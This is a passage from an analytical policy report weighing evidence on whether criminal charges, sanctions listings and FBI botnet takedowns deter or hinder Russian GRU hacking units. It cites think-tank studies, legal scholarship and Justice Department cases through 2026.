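Maurer and Hinck want charges to become "persistent law enforcement", a routine consequence that states expect when they use hackers. But they also warn that charges lose value as they become commonplace. In their later article, they mention an experiment at Israeli day-care centres, where fining parents for collecting their children late made lateness more common because parents started to treat the fine as a price. Similarly, a GRU officer could come to see a ban on holidays in the West as a condition of the job.

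### How a published name could make operations harder

Supporters of these measures argue that publishing an officer's name removes the secrecy that protected his travel and career. They say this makes it harder for the GRU to recruit people and send them abroad, so its operations take more resources.

The loss of secrecy is well documented, most clearly in Bellingcat's use of the Dutch disclosures to find other people linked to Unit 26165.

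People who are charged also face a legal risk when they travel. The United States has extradition treaties with more than 100 countries, any of which might arrest someone it has charged. Baratov received a five-year sentence, but he was a freelancer living in Canada, and officers based in Moscow are harder to reach. Hinck and Maurer's 2020 article found that only 6% of the people charged had been arrested. The others may travel less as a result of the charges, but this is an inference.

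Hinck and Maurer point out that American prosecutors probably had no charges ready when the Dutch caught the GRU team in The Hague. Charges can restrict officers' travel only after investigators have identified them.

There is less evidence that charges harm hackers' careers. Carlin told his Harvard audience that hackers' anonymity is "the key to their livelihood", because customers and partners avoid those who have attracted attention. This is plausible for people who sell their services. But Maurer and Hinck acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether charges have deterred such people from working for states, since there has been little detailed follow-up on those who remain abroad.

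Hickey presented the effect on recruitment as a guess. In an October 2020 interview in The Record, *A Conversation With the DoJ Attorney Who Is Exposing State-Sponsored Hackers*, he described a talented person in their early twenties who learns that they can never safely leave the country. He said "I have to imagine" that their peers would think twice about the same work, but he offered no evidence from recruiters or recruits.

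Hickey was more definite about how charges affect operations. He said officials often see signs that groups "pause and retool" after being charged, while they try to work out how the Americans found them and whether they have an informer. This is the most important observation in the argument because it concerns what hackers do. But he did not name a group or say how long any pause lasted, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

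Retooling can both help and hurt defenders. Hackers who adopt stricter security may work more slowly, which Maurer and Hinck count as a cost to the state that employs them, but the same precautions can make the next attack harder to detect. Whether defenders gain overall depends on which effect is larger, and nobody has published an estimate of either.

### What sanctions specialists say

In September 2025 RUSI, a defence and security think tank in London, held the first meeting of its Cyber Sanctions Taskforce. Current and former officials from Britain, the United States and the EU discussed state-backed hacking with researchers and experts from private companies, on condition that their remarks would not be attributed to them. RUSI supplemented the discussion with official documents and published research, but its report records expert opinion and does not measure the effects of sanctions.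 Some participants had presumably worked on the policies they were assessing.

The participants wanted sanctions to make attacks slower, riskier and more expensive, but did not expect sanctions to prevent every attack. One of them called the aim "toxification", meaning that others should become afraid to deal with anyone on the list.

The taskforce thought that sanctions listings work least well against intelligence officers. Russian operatives have sometimes won praise at home after being sanctioned, so a listing may even help an officer's reputation. Suppliers, including cryptocurrency exchanges, technology firms and data brokers, are more vulnerable because they need banks and international customers. Criminal groups are even more vulnerable. When a listing damages a gang's reputation, its partners may leave and it may have to rebrand. The taskforce cited LockBit, a ransomware group that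 lost credibility after governments exposed it and disrupted its operations.

The effect of sanctions also varies by country. Participants said that sanctions had limited Iranian hackers' access to Western technology and finance, and that North Koreans were still stealing cryptocurrency but had more trouble turning it into usable money. These examples support the idea that sanctions create friction, but these hackers depend on foreign technology or on cashing out stolen funds. GRU sabotage, such as wiping a Ukrainian ministry's computers, does not produce stolen funds that need to be cashed out.

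The participants also agreed with Carlin that measures work best together. They said a sanctions listing does little alone but can do more alongside criminal charges, technical warnings and diplomatic protests. Speed helps too, because sanctions imposed years after an attack seem detached from it. British officials doubted that their country could achieve much in this field by acting alone.

RUSI acknowledges the lack of data. Several experts said there was little evidence that EU cyber sanctions had caused significant financial disruption, and some blamed poor monitoring. RUSI recommends that governments say in advance what behaviour a sanction is meant to change, so that someone can later check whether it did.

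### Can a criminal label deter?

Melissa Nguyen, a lawyer and political scientist, makes a bolder claim than Carnegie's researchers or the taskforce. In her dissertation at the University of California, Los Angeles, *Facing the Faceless Adversaries* (2022), she argues that charges can deter attacks even when the accused will probably never stand trial. She calls these "bare indictments" and defines them as charges against citizens of countries with no extradition treaty with the United States.

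Her theory begins with a standard model of deterrence, in which people refrain from an attack if they expect its costs to outweigh its benefits:

probability of cost × size of cost > probability of benefit × size of benefit

An indictment changes this calculation, she argues, by publicly labelling the hacker a "criminal outcast". The effect depends on what the hacker wants. A hacker or government seeking prestige gains less from the attack, because criminals have low status. For someone who hacks for excitement, the embarrassment and travel restrictions can outweigh the fun. The label does little to discourage a thief, since stolen money keeps its value.

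Nguyen compiled 50 indictments of Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean citizens under the main US hacking law. She then chose cases for closer study and compared the hackers' activity before and after the charges became public.

Nguyen's main case is the 2014 indictment of the Chinese officers. The security company Mandiant had publicly identified their unit in February 2013, and Obama had repeatedly complained to Xi, but the intrusions continued at much the same level until around the time of the charges, when they fell sharply. Nguyen concludes that the criminal accusation made the difference, since the attribution was already public. But Su Bin was arrested only a month after the charges, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two by their timing.

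Prosecutors charged two Iranians in November 2018 with running the SamSam ransomware scheme, and nobody appears to have used the ransomware again. But charges in February 2021 did not deter North Korean hackers accused of huge thefts. Investigators blamed their group for stealing more than $600 million in cryptocurrency in March 2022.

These results fit the theory only if Nguyen has judged the hackers' motives correctly. She classifies the SamSam pair as mainly seeking thrills, though they had collected more than $6 million in ransoms. If she had classed them as profit-seekers, the case would have counted against the theory. The pair might also have stopped because they had made enough money, or switched to a different program.

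The dissertation offers little support for charging the GRU. Nguyen finds that indictments did not deter disinformation campaigns by Russian state hackers. Her 50 cases include the NotPetya indictment, but she does not list it as evidence for her hypotheses. Her abstract describes the causal link between indictments and deterrence as not yet "rigorously proven", and she offers her case studies to show that indictments can deter. But she compares only a few chosen cases before and after the charges, so other causes could explain any change, as the Chinese case shows.

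She disagrees with the RUSI taskforce about combining measures. She argues that a government that imposes charges and sanctions together gives up a threat it could have used later, leaving the hackers with nothing more to fear. Her example is Iran's Mabna Institute, which was not deterred when the United States charged it with stealing university research and sanctioned it on the same day in March 2018. The two views may suit different targets. Holding sanctions back makes sense against someone who might still be persuaded to stop, while imposing everything at once may do more to obstruct a company that will carry on regardless.

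Nguyen also considers bare indictments cheap, because a government doesn't have to pay for a trial if it never catches the defendants. That leaves out the investigation, which can take years. A measure that hinders the GRU only slightly may still be worth taking if it requires little from a government, but that assessment should include the work of investigators and prosecutors.

### What would show that this view is wrong

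Almost no evidence could disprove the claim that the measures cause "some friction". If a GRU unit goes quiet after an indictment, defenders of the measures can say that the charges worked. If the unit keeps attacking, they can say that it would otherwise have attacked more. If it improves its security, they can count the extra effort as a cost. E&E News' *Rod Rosenstein to cyber criminals* quotes Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, as saying that there was "not much evidence either way" about American efforts to deter hackers.

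The claim becomes testable once its defenders say where the friction should appear and how large it should be. If charged units pause and retool, their attacks should become rarer or simpler for some months, compared with both their own earlier activity and that of similar unexposed units. If repeated indictments produced no such change, that would be strong evidence against the argument. Axios' *Codebook* (2018) reports one unfavourable result. Less than a month after the United States publicly charged a North Korean hacker, the security company FireEye found that the exposure had done nothing to curb the country's online bank robberies. Looking for a drop in activity after exposure is the right kind of test, though a month is a short time and Nguyen's theory does not predict that thieves would stop.

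This view would be weaker if exposed officers kept their postings, travelled freely and won promotion, or if they went on to carry out new attacks. Kovalev's appearance in two indictments raises the possibility of new attacks. The view would also be weaker if the GRU still recruited equally good students on the same terms, or if listed server companies kept their banks and customers.

Western intelligence services probably already know some of this. Maurer and Hinck note that whether charges had disruptive effects may remain classified even when the charges are public. Governments could release some of what they know without identifying their sources, for example by saying whether Unit 74455 paused its operations after October 2020 and for how long.

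## The case that the measures have failed

Critics think the public record already shows that these measures have failed. American prosecutors have been charging foreign state hackers since 2014, but hardly any of the accused have gone to prison, and the attacks have continued. Some critics add that the charges make things worse because they show that the United States has no stronger response.

### The argument began with China

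In December 2018, just after prosecutors had charged two more Chinese hackers with stealing companies' secrets, Goldsmith and Williams (2018), law scholars from Harvard and Yale, wrote in *The Failure of the United States’ Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy* that the policy of indicting Chinese hackers "appears to be a magnificent failure". They argued that charged hackers could no longer travel safely and might be embarrassed, but that China was gaining commercial secrets worth billions of dollars and a huge collection of data on American citizens. They saw no reason why a few hackers' difficulties would change decisions made in Beijing.

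Goldsmith and Williams also rejected the best evidence for the policy, President Xi's promise in September 2015 to stop stealing trade secrets for Chinese companies. The charges of 2017 and 2018 described thefts committed after that promise. They thought the apparent lull in theft more likely came from hackers learning to hide better and from Xi's crackdown on those who stole without permission.

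Their verdict was narrower than the phrase "magnificent failure" suggests. They judged the charges on the public record and against the government's stated aims, and accepted that the policy might be helping in ways outsiders could not see, alongside trade measures or secret operations.

Two days after prosecutors announced the NotPetya charges, Goldsmith (2020) applied the argument to the GRU cases in *The Puzzle of the GRU Indictment*. He asked why officials would hold a press conference to praise indictments that "communicate weakness". He recalled President Obama's view in December 2016 that anyone who expected public shaming to work misread Russian thinking. But he conceded that nobody could know whether the charges deterred Russia "at the margins".

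### What the 2020 indictment added

Peter Machtiger, who studied law at New York University, criticised the same charges more fully in *The Latest GRU Indictment*, published on 29 October 2020 by Just Security, a website on law and national security. He points out that each of the six groups of attacks had already been attributed to the GRU. For instance, the Treasury had sanctioned the GRU over NotPetya in March 2018, and in February 2020 the US secretary of state had blamed its Unit 74455 for the attacks on Georgia.

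His evidence is weaker for some of the other attacks. He cites private researchers on the French election and a leak by unnamed American officials on the Winter Olympics, neither of which is an official accusation. In the indictment, prosecutors made those accusations official and added details of which officers had allegedly written which parts of the malware.

Machtiger cites the case of Anatoliy Kovalev. Prosecutors charged him in July 2018 over the 2016 US election, the Treasury sanctioned him, and prosecutors charged him again in October 2020. Machtiger concludes that Kovalev and his colleagues either did not much mind the consequences or feared their employer more.

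The second indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Yuriy Sergeyevich Andrienko* (2020), does not show that Kovalev ignored the first. Every dated act that prosecutors attribute to him by name falls between April 2017 and April 2018, before he was first charged in July 2018. The new charges therefore show that investigators had learned more about his earlier work. However, prosecutors do say that the conspiracy lasted until October 2019, and they do not say that he left it.

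Machtiger (2022) later made much the same concession in *Deconstructing the U.S. Policy of Indicting Malicious State Cyber Actors*. Two indictments may cover the same period, so repeat defendants are not necessarily proof that charges do not deter, though Machtiger calls it "tempting" to treat them that way.

The record of Kovalev's unit, Unit 74455, supports the sceptics better. Prosecutors allege that Artem Ochichenko was probing the Georgian parliament's network in the summer of 2019, a year after officers of the unit were first charged, and that the unit attacked thousands of Georgian websites that October.

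Prosecutors also accuse Kovalev of sending malicious emails to Russian property companies and car dealers, apparently for his own profit. This accusation may have hurt him more than the charges did, because an officer would probably not want his superiors to read it.

In the same Just Security article, Machtiger complained that six years of charges had not brought a single foreign state hacker before an American judge. He was writing in October 2020, so the claim doesn't cover later arrests. Even then it was true only of government employees. An American court had already sentenced Karim Baratov, a Canadian who hacked for FSB officers. Baratov fits the definition of state hackers that Machtiger had given six months earlier in Just Security's *Disrupt, Don't Indict* (2020), which included people outside government who work on a state's behalf.

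### From stolen secrets to sabotage

In the Russian cases, as in the Chinese ones, the measures inconvenience a few officers, which is minor compared with what the government wants to achieve. But sabotage differs from theft in ways that change the argument.

Goldsmith compares the little harm that the charges do to Russia with the billions of dollars of damage that Russia causes. But the damage figures do not measure Russia's gain, because a saboteur, unlike a thief, does not collect what his victims lose. None of the money that NotPetya cost Maersk or Merck went to Moscow, and the program also hit the Russian oil company Rosneft. Russia's gain was whatever military or political advantage came from disrupting Ukraine, and that may have been large.

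Sabotage is also harder to hide than theft. When American companies detected fewer Chinese thefts, Goldsmith and Williams could argue that the hackers had become stealthier. Everyone affected by a blackout notices it, even if they don't know who caused it, so a real fall in destructive attacks should be easier to see.

For the same reason, their warning that a government can harm itself by publicising an intrusion it cannot punish applies less well to the GRU. The warning makes sense for a theft that few people know about, but NotPetya had shut down hospital systems and a global shipping company months before any Western government accused Russia.

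The Russian record is, in one respect, stronger evidence than the Chinese one that the measures have failed. When Goldsmith and Williams wrote, the United States had not yet imposed economic sanctions on China for commercial hacking, so they could still hope that sanctions would work where charges had not. The United States has sanctioned the GRU and many of its officers, and the attacks have continued. But the sanctions Goldsmith and Williams had in mind would also have hit companies that profited from stolen secrets, and NotPetya had no such beneficiaries.

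### Why small penalties might not deter Russia

Sceptics argue that the Russian state decides whether to attack, so penalties on individual officers do not reach the people who make that decision. They also argue that these penalties do the state almost no harm, and that each time a government answers a serious attack with a light penalty, Russia and other countries learn to expect nothing worse. If all this is true, more charges will not reduce attacks and may encourage them.

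Machtiger directs the argument at indictments and would keep sanctions for senior officials who can influence policy. But it applies almost as well to asset freezes against officers who have no assets abroad.

The premise about who decides is mostly right, since an officer of Unit 74455 does not choose whether Russia attacks Ukraine's power grid. Machtiger compares state hackers to soldiers, because countries hold an enemy state responsible for armed force rather than charging each of its soldiers with murder. The comparison is limited because soldiers' immunity protects lawful acts of war, and the United States was not at war with Russia when NotPetya infected a Pennsylvania hospital's computers.

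A state can also give the work to someone else. In *Attribution by Indictment*, Keitner (2019) cites a newspaper report that China moved commercial hacking from its military to a civilian agency after the 2014 charges.

Still, a state needs people to do the work, and those outside its chain of command can refuse. Machtiger notes that after Baratov's arrest, either governments or foreign freelancers seemed reluctant to repeat the arrangement. Physical sabotage depends even more on hired help. Poland's Internal Security Agency reported in May 2026 that Russia was turning from one-off recruits to organised crime networks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Some of the earlier recruits did not know they were working for Moscow, so the threat of being exposed as Russian agents could not have deterred them. A professional gang can weigh that risk, but it may ask for more money instead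 of refusing the work.

The strongest part of the case is the claim that the penalties do little harm to those they target. The penalties are also rare. Machtiger cites a database of 155 suspected state hacking operations that affected American targets between 2005 and 2020, and counts about fifteen indictments, some of which cover several operations. Someone planning an attack can therefore reasonably expect no charges.

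Colonel Paweł Szota, Poland's foreign intelligence chief, said in a June 2026 interview with Rzeczpospolita, *Szef Agencji Wywiadu dla „Rzeczpospolitej”* (2026), that Russia would go on testing NATO and shifting red lines because it knows that the alliance reacts politically and not militarily. Großwald's *EU Names FSB Centre 16 for a Decade of Cyber Sabotage* (2026), a newsletter article on the July sanctions, attributes a blunter claim to him, that Russia keeps "pushing red lines" because it suffers little for doing so.

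In the interview, Szota was talking about the whole Western response, of which charges and sanctions on officers are a small part. He also argued, according to NV's *Polish intelligence chief warns of Russian provocations in Baltics*, that the Kremlin is prepared to sacrifice Russians' living standards and the economy. If so, even penalties much larger than a travel ban might not stop it.

There is less evidence that mild penalties embolden anyone. The argument holds only if foreign governments believe the public penalty is the whole response. Goldsmith and Williams reply that secret retaliation cannot deter countries that never hear of it. That is fair, but the GRU would presumably notice retaliation against itself. Goldsmith and Williams also need to show that an indictment looks weaker than silence. Machtiger writes only that countries "may actually grow more emboldened", and neither he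 nor Goldsmith and Williams identify a government that attacked because it had seen the United States respond with charges.

Machtiger worries that once charges become the normal response, others may take their absence after a major attack as a sign that investigators could not solve it. When he wrote in 2022, prosecutors had not charged anyone in the SVR, the civilian service behind the SolarWinds intrusions into American government networks. Observers could not tell whether prosecutors lacked evidence, were protecting a source or regarded the operation as ordinary spying.

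### Lost sources, reprisals and false reassurance

Sceptics also fear that the GRU learns from detailed charges how to hide. Machtiger cites the photographs on the FBI's wanted poster. Aric Toler of Bellingcat worked out that the FBI had almost certainly obtained them through FindClone, a Russian facial recognition site that matches a picture to someone's social media profile. The GRU could respond by removing its officers' photographs from such sites, which would make the officers harder to identify next time.

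FindClone was hardly a secret source, however, and officials vet indictments to protect secret sources. Machtiger accepts that the vetting is thorough but says small disclosures can slip through. Outsiders cannot measure the loss, since a government that lost a valuable source this way would probably not announce it. A press release would carry less risk because it needs less detail.

A trial would put intelligence sources at greater risk than an indictment does. Goldsmith observed that prosecutors would find it very hard to prove the 2014 charges without revealing how the United States spies on China. A defendant who appears in court can demand to see evidence, and a company can send lawyers without anyone risking arrest. *Foreign Hackers Have Made It Harder for the U.S. to Prosecute Them* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020) describes the dropping of charges against two Russian companies as a new challenge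 to the American strategy. GRU officers who stay in Russia never appear in court, which frustrates prosecutors but also protects the sources.

Another danger is that Russia will copy the practice. The Benton Institute's *The Chinese hacking indictments*, a commentary on the 2014 charges, warns that they set a precedent for foreign powers to indict uniformed military personnel. American hackers have done much that could be charged by that standard. Machtiger concedes that most countries would not extradite an American to Russia, but a Russian request through Interpol, the international police organisation, could still lead to cancelled visas, financial trouble and large legal bills.

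Russia hardly needs an American precedent, since it is already accused of abusing Interpol's system. The precedent matters more in neutral countries, whose officials may ask why an American officer deserves protection that a Russian one does not. Washington has a stronger answer when the Russian is charged with wiping a hospital's computers than when he is charged with entering a foreign power grid. According to unconfirmed reports that Machtiger cites, US Cyber Command has entered one too.

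Charges might also provoke other kinds of reprisal. *U.S. indicts alleged grid hackers. Could it backfire?* (Vasquez, 2020) reported experts' warnings of such reprisals the day after prosecutors announced the NotPetya case. But Russia was already attacking Western targets before 2020, and its war in Ukraine gives it a stronger motive than an indictment does.

The last complaint is that charges and listings let governments appear to act while they avoid harder decisions. Goldsmith and Williams cite a report that in December 2018 the US Treasury secretary blocked financial sanctions on Chinese organisations to protect trade talks. The indictment went ahead without them. Großwald reports that the EU imported a record 9.89 million tonnes of liquefied gas from Russia's Yamal project in the half-year before it announced its July 2026 listings.

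In both cases governments took the easier measure and postponed the harder one, but this does not show that the first caused the delay. Trade talks held up the Chinese sanctions and economic interests held up the EU's larger package, and those obstacles would have remained even if prosecutors and ministers had done nothing. The complaint would be stronger if officials had cited charges or listings as a reason to do no more. James Lewis of CSIS defends the 2020 charges as part of an effort to create consequences for breaking agreed norms.

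### The wider doubt about deterrence

Some researchers doubt that anyone knows whether punishment deters hackers. Stefan Soesanto, a cyber defence researcher at ETH Zürich, blames a shortage of data. Armed forces keep their operations secret, so academics have applied theories developed for other kinds of conflict to hacking without being able to test them properly. In *Cyber Deterrence Revisited*, Soesanto (2022) also asks what governments are trying to deter, which affects any verdict on the measures. A policy meant to stop every intrusion is bound to fail, while one meant to stop only attacks comparable to an armed assault may seem to succeed because such attacks are rare.

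In *Rethinking cyber deterrence in a multipolar world* (RUSI, 2025), Hurel and Mott find it unclear whether deterrence has meaningfully reduced the frequency, scale or severity of attacks on critical infrastructure, but they do not recommend abandoning it. They consider how Britain and its allies could deter another attack after a hypothetical state cyberattack that disrupts essential British services for a sustained period and threatens lives. They recommend combining many measures over time, including some from outside cyberspace, and tailoring them to the adversary.

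Hurel and Mott also note that the West has not suffered a catastrophic nationwide cyberattack. Fear of military retaliation, good defences or a lack of interest in attempting one might each explain that, so it would be rash to credit indictments.

The lack of data that makes the measures' effect unclear also makes it hard for sceptics to show that they have failed. Continued attacks prove that the measures have not stopped the GRU, but not how many attacks there would have been without them. Machtiger wrote in 2022 that the persistence of state hacking suggests that indictments "(or any policy)" probably have little deterrent effect. If no policy deters, the failure of indictments to deter is a poor reason to prefer another tool. Even removing attackers' means may achieve less than its supporters hope. Soesanto quotes Europol, the EU's police agency, which concluded in 2021 that successful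 disruption of criminal networks has little long-term effect on organised crime as a whole.

### A narrower use of charges

In April 2020 Machtiger wanted prosecutors to stop charging state hackers almost entirely. Two years later he proposed that they always charge hired hackers who break American law, but charge government employees only for operations that fall outside legitimate state activity and harm American individuals or private organisations. That test would exclude ordinary espionage but usually include destroying data.

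NotPetya's damage to the Heritage Valley hospitals easily passes that test. The attacks on Ukraine's power grid and Georgia's websites would not pass, because the victims were foreign. Machtiger would give the evidence to those countries and leave any public accusation to diplomats or security officials. The 2024 WhisperGate case would probably cover only its one civilian defendant, Amin Stigal, since the main American target was a government agency. Machtiger would leave the five officers of Unit 29155 to intelligence services, diplomats and the military.

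## The case for disruption and wider pressure

An indictment does not shut down the GRU's servers or stop its hackers from working. Some officials and researchers would therefore focus first on disrupting the means of attack, such as hijacked routers and rented servers, and on putting pressure on the Russian state as a whole. They would use charges and sanctions listings to support these measures.

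### Persistent engagement

US Cyber Command, the military's command for computer networks, set out its version of the idea in 2018 in a doctrine called persistent engagement. Under it, the command's hackers work against adversaries' networks continuously instead of waiting for an attack and then punishing it. Michael Fischerkeller, a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, and Richard Harknett, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, developed much of the theory. Their work is not independent of the command, because Harknett had been a resident scholar there and advised on the doctrine's core concepts.

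Fischerkeller and Harknett (2018), in *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics, and Escalation*, argue that because computer networks are interconnected, rival states can always reach each other's networks, even when a border keeps their armies apart. The doctrine calls this condition "constant contact". Software also changes constantly, so new weaknesses keep appearing and no defence or hacking tool works for long. They conclude that a state that acts only after an attack will always be late, so it has to keep searching for weaknesses in its own networks and its rivals', and try to reach them before its rivals do.

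Cyber Command wants to make American networks more resilient and to "defend forward", confronting hostile activity as close as possible to where it starts. It argues that this would force many adversaries to move resources into defence and attack less. Unlike deterrence, this approach does not depend on changing anyone's mind in Moscow, because an officer who has lost his server cannot use it even if his superiors still want the attack.

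Fischerkeller and Harknett's theory also holds that states have settled into an "agreed competition" in cyberspace, where they spy, steal and interfere but avoid effects comparable to an armed attack. Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist, had earlier observed that enemies in a limited conflict often respect boundaries they have never discussed. States have reason to respect them in cyberspace, because a cyberwar would be long and expensive and bring few lasting gains, and the victim could claim a right to respond with conventional weapons. *Through Persistent Engagement, the U.S. Can Influence 'Agreed Competition'* (2019) gives the example of North Korea, which steals money by hacking while the United States tries to stop it. Both sides appear to avoid tampering with the integrity of a currency, which could bring down the financial system.

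GRU sabotage doesn't fit this picture well. The 2018 article suggests that destructive attacks on critical infrastructure will probably look too risky to America's adversaries. By then Unit 74455 had already cut power in Ukraine twice, and NotPetya had shut down hospital systems in Pennsylvania. The United States answered NotPetya with sanctions and charges, so perhaps it too regarded the attack as below the limit, but in that case the limit protects very little.

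Cyber Command publishes little about particular operations, so the doctrine is hard to judge from outside. The FBI's actions against GRU router networks are much better documented. They are police work, done under a judge's order and mostly on American devices, but they also aim to take away the attacker's means of attack.

### How the FBI takes down a router network

A GRU officer who logs into a foreign ministry's email from a Moscow IP address attracts attention. If he works through a hijacked home router in Pennsylvania, the ministry sees an ordinary American connection. Hackers therefore link such devices into botnets, which are networks controlled from a few servers.

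Owners of hacked devices usually don't know about the hack, and the FBI cannot visit them all. Prosecutors instead ask a judge for permission to enter the devices remotely, and describe in the court papers what the agents' commands will do. Since December 2016, a federal rule has let one judge approve such a search for hacked computers in five or more judicial districts, so prosecutors do not need a separate warrant in each.

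| Date | Network | Prosecutors | Devices | What the FBI did | When the hackers rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | VPNFilter (Unit 74455) | Western Pennsylvania | About 500,000 | Seized a web address; deleted nothing from the devices | Successor active by about June 2019 |
| March 2022 | Cyclops Blink (Unit 74455) | Western Pennsylvania | Thousands | Deleted malware from the control devices and closed the ports used to manage them | Not known |
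| January 2024 | Moobot (Unit 26165) | Eastern Pennsylvania | Hundreds, or over 1,000 by another FBI count | Deleted files and blocked remote access | Early February 2024 |
| April 2026 | Hijacked TP-Link routers (Unit 26165) | Eastern Pennsylvania | Thousands worldwide; the US part covered more than 23 states | Restored settings and blocked re-entry | Not known |

In 2018 the FBI disrupted the VPNFilter botnet without entering the infected routers. Rebooting a router wiped the malware's second stage, which did the damage, but the first stage survived and contacted a web address for a new copy. The Justice Department obtained court orders to seize that address, and the FBI asked owners to reboot. The surviving first stages then contacted an FBI server, which recorded where they were. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security group, passed the list to internet providers and national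 response teams. SecurityWeek's *U.S. Disrupts Russian Botnet of 500,000 Hacked Routers* gives the usual estimate of 500,000 infected devices, and the FBI's *Foreign Cyber Actors Target Home and Office Routers and Networked Devices Worldwide* warned that VPNFilter could also make routers unusable.

Cyclops Blink, the apparent successor to VPNFilter, shows why officials seek court approval to remove malware themselves. On 23 February 2022, the day before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, British and American agencies published a warning about it, and WatchGuard, which made many of the infected firewalls, released a removal tool. Owners cleaned thousands of devices, but by mid-March most of those originally infected still were. A court first authorised action on 18 March. According to the Justice Department, agents then used the malware's own communications to copy it and delete it from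 the firewalls that controlled the network. The thousands of devices under those firewalls' control stayed infected, but Unit 74455 could no longer reach them through the firewalls.

In January 2024, the FBI disrupted a network of hacked routers that the GRU's Unit 26165 was using for spying. Criminals had built the network by installing a program called Moobot on Ubiquiti routers that still had their factory passwords, and the GRU then added its own files to turn the routers into a spying tool. Like the GRU, the FBI sent its commands through Moobot. It copied and deleted the stolen data and the hackers' files, then changed the firewall rules to shut out remote users. The Justice Department warned that an owner who reset the router without changing the password would leave it open to the same attack.

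In the most recent case, Unit 26165 changed a single setting on routers to send their Domain Name System (DNS) lookups to its own servers. DNS turns the name of a website into the numerical address of a server. The unit's servers gave correct answers for most names but sent selected victims to a machine that intercepted their connection to their email service and collected passwords. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the hackers did not need to install malware on the routers. In April 2026 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had reset the DNS settings on compromised American routers, collected evidence and closed the hackers' way in.

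The method is now routine against other hackers too. In August 2026 the Justice Department (2026) seized the web domains of two hacking platforms that Chinese state hackers used against American infrastructure. A few days later, American and European authorities cut more than 15,000 computers off from a criminal network that had no central server to seize (Martin, 2026, *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*).

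A takedown does not require prosecutors to identify an officer, and it works even if he never leaves Russia. Its value against sabotage is less certain. The networks taken down in 2024 and 2026 were used for espionage. VPNFilter and Cyclops Blink belonged to the GRU's main sabotage unit and could have supported destructive attacks, but the Justice Department did not say it had prevented a particular attack. The officers behind NotPetya allegedly rerouted the update traffic for little more than three hours, which is hardly long enough to find the server and get a judge's approval to act. Ukraine blames the same unit for the attack on Kyivstar, which came 21 months after the FBI broke up Cyclops Blink.

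### The American strategy of March 2026

On 6 March 2026 the Trump administration put disruption first in its cyber policy. *President Trump’s Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) promises offensive as well as defensive operations and the use of "all instruments of national power to raise the costs" of aggression, with responses not confined to cyberspace. Indictments and sanctions still have a role, since the administration also promises to "pursue hackers and spies" and to sanction foreign hacking companies.

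The second Trump administration's cyber strategy never mentions Russia or China. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Has a Cyber Strategy. Does It Have a Plan?* notes that the first Trump administration named both in its 2018 strategy, along with Iran and North Korea. The omission matters for a policy of imposing harsher consequences, because adversaries need to know which acts will bring which consequences. As examples of American power, the administration cites the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites and the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Neither was a response to a cyberattack, so the GRU cannot infer from them how the United States would respond to another NotPetya.

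Much of the language is also older than it sounds. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the Biden administration's 2023 strategy already called for using "all instruments of national power" to disrupt dangerous hackers. Sidley's *The New Cyber Doctrine of the United States* reports that Congress has provided $1 billion for offensive cyber operations as part of an effort to strengthen the military command for the Indo-Pacific, so this new money is most likely meant for an adversary other than Russia.

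Under the strategy, companies are to receive "incentives to identify and disrupt adversary networks", but lawyers and analysts disagree about what companies would be expected to do. In *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026), the Congressional Research Service reads this as suggesting that companies will act against hackers directly and independently. It asks who would vet them, who would approve their targets and who would be liable for mistakes. Sidley says the strategy does not permit companies to "hack back", or break into an attacker's computers. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks it may only mean more of the existing cooperation, in which technology companies help the Justice Department find and shut down botnets.

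The administration has weakened one of the agencies that this cooperation depends on. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps American companies and public bodies defend their networks, and it co-issued the 2022 warning about Cyclops Blink. Just Security reports significant budget cuts at CISA, and says that agencies that took years to build have lost experienced people through dismissals and resignations. This harms disruption as well as defence, because a takedown only gives someone time to repair the devices. The Cipher Brief's *Trump’s Cyber Strategy Is a Strong Playbook* (2026) supports the plan but says its success depends on execution. Five days after the launch, the Congressional Research Service noted that the promised action plan had apparently not been released.

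Pressure outside cyberspace has some record of working, though not against Russia. *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium* (Healey and Snyder, 2026) credits sustained political pressure with the temporary drop in Chinese commercial theft after 2013, one of the steepest falls in hostile activity. The indictments of that period may also have contributed. Russia is a harder case because Western governments have already imposed heavy sanctions on it for invading Ukraine. A further sanction for sabotage would add only a little to these, and the Kremlin would have no reason to expect relief if the GRU stopped hacking but the war went on.

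### Hitting the suppliers together

The most developed plan for combining these tools comes from Chatham House, a London think tank. In *Holding state-sponsored hackers and other cyber proxies to account*, Hakmeh, Moynihan and Prakash (2026) studied the criminals, companies and activists who helped Russia's cyber campaign against Ukraine, mainly between 2022 and 2024. These proxies include hackers commissioned by the intelligence services, ransomware gangs tolerated by the state, and firms that sell hosting or launder cryptocurrency for profit.

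Hakmeh and colleagues find that Western and Ukrainian measures have produced tactical successes without weakening these proxies strategically. Some evidence suggested that ransomware attacks fell significantly after police broke up the ransomware group LockBit and struck at other networks. But many groups re-formed under new names or moved to other crimes, such as stealing data for extortion. They attribute this partly to prosecutors, sanctions officials and intelligence agencies working under different mandates and at different times, and often leaving the proxies' suppliers alone.

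Hakmeh and colleagues want governments to pair prosecutions with simultaneous sanctions on infrastructure providers, and to plan disruption campaigns whose effects build on one another. The targets would include hosting firms, payment processors, cryptocurrency exchanges and technology suppliers. If police seized a gang's servers in March but ministers didn't sanction its cryptocurrency exchange until November, the gang could use money from the exchange to rent new servers in April, then find another exchange while those servers kept running. Losing both in the same week would be much harder to survive. Hakmeh and colleagues also want at least the United States, Britain, the EU, Australia, Canada and Japan to coordinate, and they propose giving companies clear duties and legal protection when they help.

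This agrees with the RUSI taskforce's view that suppliers are more vulnerable than intelligence officers, and the July 2026 listings of Media Land and ML.Cloud were a step towards targeting suppliers. It is less clear how much this pressure would hurt the GRU itself. Its officers use criminals' infrastructure, as the Moobot case shows. But a military service can build its own networks if it can no longer use criminal ones, and Unit 74455 has done so at least twice.

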